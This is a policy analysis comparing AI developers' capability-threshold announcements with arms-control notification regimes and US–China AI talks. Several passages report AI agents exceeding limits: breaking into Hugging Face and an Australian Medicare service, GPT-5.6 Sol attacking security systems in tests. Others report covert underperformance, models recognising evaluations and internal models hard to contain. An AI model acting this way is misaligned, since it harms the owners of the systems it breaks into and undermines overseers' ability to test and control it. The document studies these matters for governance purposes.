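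In one trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those who used the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not think this proved that the model had reached the threshold, but the result was too close to rule it out. It therefore introduced stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

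Anthropic announced this on the day it released the model, and it is unclear how long it had known. The policy said that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month, so a gap of several weeks would have been normal. Eight days before the announcement, the company had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, and it had a reasonable argument that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. But a company that writes its own policy can change the safeguards a threshold requires shortly before announcing that a model has reached it.

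OpenAI gave more warning, saying in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology, a month before it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached it. That December, the company began assuming that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). It first applied the High level to cyberattacks two months later. In both cases, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had the ability in question.

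A developer has less to gain from testing late or half-heartedly if it must treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, poor testing should have made the duty more likely to apply, because the company would have been unable to show that the model was safe. But the company still judged its own evidence. The rule also makes announcements less informative. Anthropic acknowledged that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out a capability although its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. Outsiders who read such an announcement cannot tell whether the model already has the capability or whether it is still a year away.

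### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's announcements about Astra are the most precisely dated. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities the night before, after several days of evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news the same day. OpenAI published its conclusion less than a day after reaching it, but nobody knows how long Astra had had those capabilities before OpenAI tested for them.

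Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence, which it published in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer that had merely opened a web page in a well-protected browser. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

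This is strong evidence of an unusual ability, but it is not enough for outsiders to fully check OpenAI's conclusion. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence that was unsafe to publish.

The consequences are also hard to compare with the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped Astra work that did not meet new security rules. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. The slowdown was partly due to an earlier incident,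 not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the release two days later. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. This may be because both lines of work took about the same time. But the dates also show how important the difference between "cannot rule out" and "meets" is, because the developer decides when to move from one to the other.

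### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) says Anthropic spoke of tens of thousands of bugs. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

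No threshold triggered the best-known announcement of a dangerous AI ability, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, because the company's policy had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the ability anyway, but a duty that applied only to listed abilities would not have covered Mythos. The announcement date also gives little indication of when Anthropic knew. Finding tens of thousands of bugs takes time, so the company must have seen signs of the ability some time before April.

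Outsiders could check parts of the claim. The British government's testers at AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, at a time when models' cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. It did better than earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, but the larger gain was in simulated attacks that require many steps.

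Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. On that estimate, the trend would have reached the same level in about November 2026. It was less clear how much the model had improved people's ability to find flaws in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model was not a break in the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed a frightening threshold. These views are compatible because a model can reach a dangerous level by steady progress.

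Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests. Axios reported that third-party testing gave a similar result for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that early users of both companies' models still needed people to direct the work and check the results. OpenAI did not consider any model before Astra to be Critical. Two companies with models of similar ability thus made very different announcements. A government that relied on the announcements alone would have misjudged the difference in ability between the models.

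### What a notice of training compute would miss

Even with these faults, people learned things from the announcements that they could not have learned from a report on a training run. A software company that learned in April 2026 that someone had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had no reason to act. The Mythos announcement showed the company that it needed to find and repair flaws in its products quickly. OpenAI's notice in August also identified the danger and gave other developers a reason to check their own models for the same ability.

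Company thresholds can also cover improvements that need little or no new training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or changed release that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes letting customers fine-tune an existing model, adding significant features, and releasing a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI gave an old model better software tools and found that it could now carry out a whole cyberattack, the framework would require a new assessment even though no training run had taken place. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for its legal duties, relies on compute thresholds.

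Activity and achievement triggers can also work together. From October 2024, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a model needed a full set of tests. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more operations, so a model trained with twice the operations and an algorithm twice as efficient would score four times as high as its predecessor. Anthropic had to run the tests after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. An activity therefore determined when to test, and the test results determined whether the stricter safeguards applied. A law based on capabilities would need a simpler first step like this one, although Anthropic described the measure as an open research question.

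### What 22 passes out of 40 can show

Suppose a policy says that a model is dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer tries 40 such tasks, and the model completes 22 of them, or 55%. It seems to have crossed the threshold, but the 40 tasks are only a sample of all those it might face. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) = 0.55 ± 0.15

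The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The whole interval would be above 50% with 26 or more passes, and below 50% with 14 or fewer. A result from 15 to 25 passes doesn't show which side of 50% the true rate is on. A developer that must report only a proven crossing would therefore not report at 22 passes, while one that must report whenever it cannot rule out a crossing would have to report at 15 or more.

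The developer would need about 380 tasks for a score of 55% to be clearly above the 50% threshold, and expert-designed tasks of this kind are expensive. Repeated testing also makes a false crossing more likely. A model whose true rate is 45% will reach 50% on a set of 40 tasks nearly one time in three. If the developer tries three separate sets, the chance of at least one apparent crossing is about two in three, so the date of the crossing depends partly on how often the developer tests.

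The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for poor elicitation, which would lower all the scores together, much as the unknown geology at Semipalatinsk skewed a whole series of yield estimates. If better tools let the model pass four of the tasks it had failed, it would have 26 passes and be clearly over the threshold, though the model had not changed. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, although it thought the effect was probably small.

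Some errors instead overstate a model's capability. A model that has seen the answers will score too high, which is why OpenAI did not rely on Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder a task the model could have managed.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation can be a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it may not. Models have become much more capable since the study.

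In its safety tests of Astra, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Better training may well explain the difference, but the result would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised that the opportunities were traps.

Models may also underperform without saying so, as OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). When a model does this in an evaluation, OpenAI's framework lets the company either find a way to elicit the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper figure. In the example of 22 passes, it might assume that the true rate was 70% or higher. Assuming a higher figure is safer, but it makes it even harder to date when the model crossed the threshold, because the figure may be well above what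 anyone has seen the model do.

### When the threshold itself moves

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been especially hard to apply. Under the 2025 policy, a model would cross the first level if it could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

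Two weeks later Anthropic introduced its new policy, which it has since revised. The research threshold now applies if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. A model that could do only the junior job would cross the old threshold but not this part of the new one.

The new threshold is also met if AI has caused progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, models normally become 9 times better in a year, measured in effective compute, so doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. To determine when the threshold was crossed, Anthropic would have to estimate the actual and normal pace, then judge whether AI caused a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, and in July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress steady while other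 sources of progress slowed down. It says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change may have been an improvement, but an outsider who compares two announcements must first check that they refer to the same threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these problems are harder to see from outside when a company does not release the model. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those the company has already discussed in public. This deadline does not limit the time between the model's first use and the determination. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 1 May, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after the model came into use.

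The rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic found that an unreleased model could replace the experts needed to design a new biological weapon, it would not have to publish this until release, unless the model also posed one of the other risks. Anthropic has a fair reason for the difference, since the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to, though a thief or an employee might. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic partly covered this case by saying that if it kept a model from public release, it would probably share the test results with a US government body instead.

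OpenAI's framework covers AI agents used only by its staff if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, but its promise to publish results applies to major deployments. OpenAI has also had gaps in its knowledge of its own models, and acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not previously monitored every internal run in which a model could use tools.

Few people know about such models, and some of them are worried. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report relied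 on insiders, some of whom thought the problem was fixable. If the report is right, the two companies may not have announced their most important threshold crossings.

OpenAI has started to tie more of its precautions to stages of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company can date each of these steps without first agreeing on what the model can do. So far the reviews are internal, and OpenAI decides how much of them to publish.

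## Proposed and agreed AI notices between states

Foreign governments know little about an unreleased American or Chinese model beyond what its developer publishes and what their spies discover. Researchers have drafted treaties that would entitle governments to more information, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The draft treaties mostly have activity triggers because they start from training compute. The channel has an incident trigger, as far as either government has described it.

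### A draft treaty with two compute thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. The treaty would prevent anyone from building such AI by limiting training runs, with the United States and China jointly in charge.

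| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| More than 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | A report before the run starts, then approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same exceptions |

The draft's ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the most advanced models in August 2025, took about three times as much compute to train as the draft allows.

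A government reporting a training run would have to give a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. This makes the report closer to a licence application than to a missile launch notice, since a state that receives a launch notice cannot stop the launch.

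The lower threshold corresponds to about a week's work for a small cluster of chips. One H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so for 16 of them:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about 7.3 days

Real training runs often reach less than half the maximum speed, so two or three weeks is more realistic. Scher and colleagues chose this level so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

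A low reporting threshold would also catch some distilled models that existing laws miss. A distilled model that took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train would fall below the draft's ban but exceed the reporting threshold by a factor of 84, so inspectors would see where its training text came from. Smaller changes would still go unreported, because fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model for one pass over 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each takes only about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

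### The power to pause a run

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they used compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They still give capabilities a role once a run has started. The technical body can ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue.

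This puts an achievement trigger inside an activity trigger. The activity gives the inspectors access, and whether the run continues depends on what they find. The inspectors judge the model, rather than the developer as under the companies' own policies. But the draft does not define "worrisome", list the abilities it has in mind or say how hard the inspectors must try to elicit them. The article on training also does not require the developer to report such an ability if its own staff find one.

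The voting rules may matter more. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could cancel an order to pause a training run in its own country. Each could also refuse to approve the other's run before it starts. The draft therefore gives a rival more power before training, when nobody knows what the model can do, than after tests have shown that it is dangerous.

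The draft's definition of superintelligence could not serve as a trigger because it covers an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely confirm that ability. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's definition of a weapon test similarly avoided arguments about intent.

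### Audits and tripwires

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a less drastic design, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It also sets a compute threshold, but developers who cross it would face close oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

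The two proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on tests. Under the conditional treaty, a very large training run can continue if the audits find no unacceptable risk, so a dangerous model could get through if the audits miss one of its abilities. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for such evidence. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which would require much more intrusive checks. They acknowledge that their own plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI.

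If states had a duty to tell each other when a model crosses a capability threshold, they would need to agree on how to define the threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed something close to this in a statement from Venice in September 2024. The statement called on national AI safety authorities to agree on model registration, disclosure, incident reporting and "tripwires". A tripwire could be a capability threshold that obliges one state to warn the others, but the statement did not set a level or say who would decide that a model had reached it. The companies' policies are a poor guide to either question, because OpenAI and Anthropic made very different announcements about models with similar hacking ability.

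### Finding the chips

Checking a declared training run requires knowing where the chips are and how they have been used. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. They would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

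Inspectors could compare such a register with the chips they find on site, but it would not help them find a site the state had left out. Syria's chemical weapons declaration had the same weakness. The draft relies on supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find undeclared chips.

Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use. A state could break the treaty with far fewer. At 40% of their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days:

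10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

The chips themselves would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could easily use. Satellites can therefore find the largest data centres but probably not the smallest ones that matter.

### Finding out what the chips did

Even a complete register would leave a lot of room for cheating. A declared site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations between two quarterly updates, roughly 30 times the draft's limit for a single run. Its owner might say the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether they had been used for training instead.

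One method is to repeat parts of the training. The researcher Yonadav Shavit described a version of it in 2023. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, together with the code and data used between them. An inspector picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random, repeats the training for each from its starting checkpoint, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

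Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and lies about 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 segments will include at least one of the false ones about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

The check takes only 6% of the original compute. But if the developer lies about only five segments, the chance of detection falls to about one in four. The inspector also has to accept small mismatches because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a clever cheat might hide changes within those mismatches. The method only tests the history of a declared model, so it cannot reveal a second model that the developer trained elsewhere.

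The main methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | The location of very large data centres | Available |
| Sales and transfer records | How many chips a site should have | Available for new chips; inspectors would have to trace many older ones |
| Inspections | Whether the chips match the register and how they are connected | Familiar from arms control, untested on this scale for AI |
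| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden runs or research | Available, but dependent on someone talking |
| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the declared code and data produced the model | Research |
| Monitoring devices and secure features in chips | What the chips are doing, with fewer inspectors | Research |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine several largely independent verification methods, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. It also found that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years of work. Scher and colleagues adopted that estimate and knew of no significant progress since then. Until such chips exist, their plan depends on inspectors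 having continuous physical access.

### Doubts about treating AI like a weapon

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security wrote in 2022 that much of what a military AI system can do depends on its software, which other states cannot see from outside and which the owner can change after an inspection. They therefore suggested limits on things that other states can observe, including computing hardware. The draft treaty follows that approach, but it must also deal with improvements in software.

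Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the draft's limit in December 2026 could produce a model about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1. In a little over four years, a run that nobody had to report could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today.

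Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes frontier AI more efficient. This goes further than the ABM Treaty, which did not restrict laboratory work. They think intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers could reveal forbidden research, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Detection is the weakest part of their plan, and it would become weaker if AI systems took over more of the research and fewer people knew about it.

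Existing models are another problem. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft limits further large-scale training of these models but does not try to recall them.

Supporters of the arms control approach can still point out that frontier training is easier to monitor than most software because it needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues claim only that states have accepted similar measures before, not that past treaties prove their plan would work. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

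### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The two countries had not held official talks on AI since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a way for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

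Both governments published short accounts of what the presidents then agreed. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The Chinese text, reproduced in ifeng's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists eight points of consensus. The seventh contains the same two items but uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

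Both texts limit the channel to incidents, but neither defines an incident, sets a deadline or requires a government to use the channel. The channel therefore lets governments send notices without creating a declaration duty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notices the two sides would exchange. By 17 November, neither government had published a threshold or said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

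A duty to give notice of AI incidents could come later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 and signed an agreement to notify each other of missile launches in 1988. But a missile launch is much easier to define than an AI incident.

If an AI agent at an American company escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington that the agent had acted without instructions could help, if Beijing believed it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. But Washington could only report what it knew, and AI companies have sometimes taken months to notice what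 their own agents did.

It is not clear that either side would expect an alert if the agent broke into a system in a third country, as an OpenAI model did in June when it entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. A dangerous ability found in a test would be even less likely to qualify for an alert. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached its Critical level, for example, was not an incident, because nothing had gone wrong.

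The September summit also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a memorandum could matter if an AI incident looked like a military attack, but the Chinese account gave few details. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue, while maintaining that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Wu and Feng, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, 2026).

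### Testing practices and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described a broader agenda in a 10 November speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not mention testing.

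If the United States and China exchanged testing practices, they would share methods rather than results, so neither government would learn what the other's models can do. The exchange could still help them prepare for a capability notice. The negotiators of START I had to agree on how to measure throw-weight before a new figure could trigger a report. American and Chinese testers would likewise need common tasks, scoring and standards of elicitation before either government could be sure what the other's scores meant.

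Sharing methods is risky because a government that learned a rival's best elicitation techniques could use them to improve its own systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even those. Tests for reliability or resistance to misuse might be safer to start with than tests of hacking ability or biological weapons design.

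Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent emphasised their agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no further step on the incident channel.

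The military understanding is a promise about conduct and requires neither side to declare anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, since a weapon can look the same whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

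## Why arms control chose activities, and whether the reasons hold for AI

States have agreed to tell one another about many activities and very few achievements. The table compares the main duties and lists the AI ones last.

| Duty | Trigger | When notice is due | Who judges first | How others can check | How a party can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch notice, 1988 | Activity: a launch | 24 hours before | Launching state | Satellites and radar | Test a type the agreement leaves out |
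| Vienna Document exercise notice | Activity: an exercise above a set size | 42 days before | State holding the exercise | Satellites, observers | Split the exercise |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, right to measure | Activity: a test planned above 50 kilotons | Before the test | Testing state | Seismometers, cable at the site | State a false plan |
| START I throw-weight report | Achievement: a higher figure shown in flight | Five days after the flight | Missile's owner | Telemetry, radar | Test below full ability |
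| Modified Code 3.1 | Activity: a decision to build a nuclear plant | At once | State | Satellites and inspectors, but only later | Misdate the decision |
| Chemical industry declaration | Activity: planned output above a threshold | 60 days before the year starts | Plant owner and government | Some inspections | Keep each plant under the threshold |
| Biological research forms | Calendar date | 15 April | State | No inspections | Describe the work and hide its purpose |
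| NIH virus-growth condition | Achievement: more than tenfold growth | At once | Research group | Reading its reports | Dispute the measure |
| EU notice for large AI models | Activity in practice: training compute | Two weeks after the developer knows | Developer | Company records | Distil a larger model |
| State AI incident reports | Incident | 24 hours to 15 days | Developer | Little, unless outsiders notice harm | Fail to look |
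| OpenAI's Critical level | Achievement: a dangerous ability | No fixed deadline | Developer | Outside testers, in part | Test late |

In every row of the table, the party that owes the notice is the first to judge whether it is due. A government knows whether it is about to launch a missile, but a laboratory has far more room to argue about whether a virus has grown too well. START I's throw-weight report is the table's only achievement trigger between states, and it depended on a flight that the other side could follow.

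Gerard Smith, who negotiated the ABM Treaty, cited the limits of satellites as one reason for his choice. The other reasons are inferences from the duties that states accepted and how well those duties worked.

### What outsiders can see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain with a formal model why it matters what outsiders can see. They study limits on weapons, but they treat voluntary reports as one way for a state to open itself to monitoring. In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other tries to find out. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if:

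[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the value of the deal, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, because the cheater loses the deal once it is caught or its new weapons become obvious.

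Suppose R is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. Doubling the chance of success to 20% raises the required chance of detection to about 88%. Technologies that can advance quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

States can do without inspections if their own spies and satellites reveal enough. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". The same governments never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman also argue that better satellites explain why the first SALT agreement succeeded after a proposed American–Soviet missile freeze had failed in 1964.

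Visibility therefore explains launch and exercise notices well. It does not explain declarations of chemical plants or biological laboratories, whose important work happens indoors.

A large AI training run is somewhere in between. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an American–Chinese agreement to declare training runs above a compute threshold in advance. He calls a large run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But a satellite can find a data centre without showing what its chips are doing. Evaluations and internal use are even harder to see because they may need only a small part of a data centre that is already running.

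Inspectors also lack an instrument for measuring what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet give results that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

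AI's military uses are also hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, which usually makes arms control difficult. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can make that distinction for a given technology and how deeply the technology is embedded in other activities. Military AI is closer to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, than to a missile silo, which has no civilian equivalent.

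An activity trigger can avoid the problem of telling uses apart by covering all of them, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's definition of a weapon test did. A duty to declare every training run above a threshold would not require anyone to decide whether the model was for military or civilian use. Embeddedness would still be a problem, because a monitor checking the declared run would be inspecting chips that also did other, possibly secret, work.

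### Events with a date

The most reliable triggers for declarations are physical events and calendar dates, rather than activities in general. A launch or a missile's eighth flight test has a clear date, but other activities do not, as the dispute over when Iran decided to build the Fordow enrichment plant shows.

Training runs meet this standard fairly well. The plan may be as hard to date as Iran's decision, but computer logs record when the run starts. The end of a run is less clear, since a developer may keep refining a model for months. Internal use can also begin before training ends. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely "during the later stages of its development".

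Evaluations have dates too, but engineers try out a model informally long before formal testing begins, so a developer could choose which of many sessions to call the start. The date a capability emerges is the least certain, because the capability may be present long before anyone finds it.

### Counting instead of judging

Activity duties also require some self-assessment. To count the troops in its Zapad exercises, Russia had to decide which drills belonged together. But activity duties leave less to judge than achievement duties do. Once two governments agree on which troops belong to an exercise, they should reach about the same total. NIH and EcoHealth could not even agree on whether virus "growth" meant genetic material or infectious virus.

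This reason holds well for AI. Two engineers with the same records should get similar figures for a model's training compute. But to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, they would have to choose the tasks, the tools and how certain they needed to be. Compute is easier to calculate, but it is only a proxy for ability.

Even with a precise count, the recipient must still decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a small nuclear test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate rather than a result from seismology. Governments negotiating over training runs would have to make similar judgements, for example about how large a hidden run they could risk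 missing.

### What a notice gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that states are often reluctant to let inspectors in, because an inspector who confirms that a state is complying may also learn how to defeat it. This reluctance makes visibility more important. A deal must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or outbuild the state that provided it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

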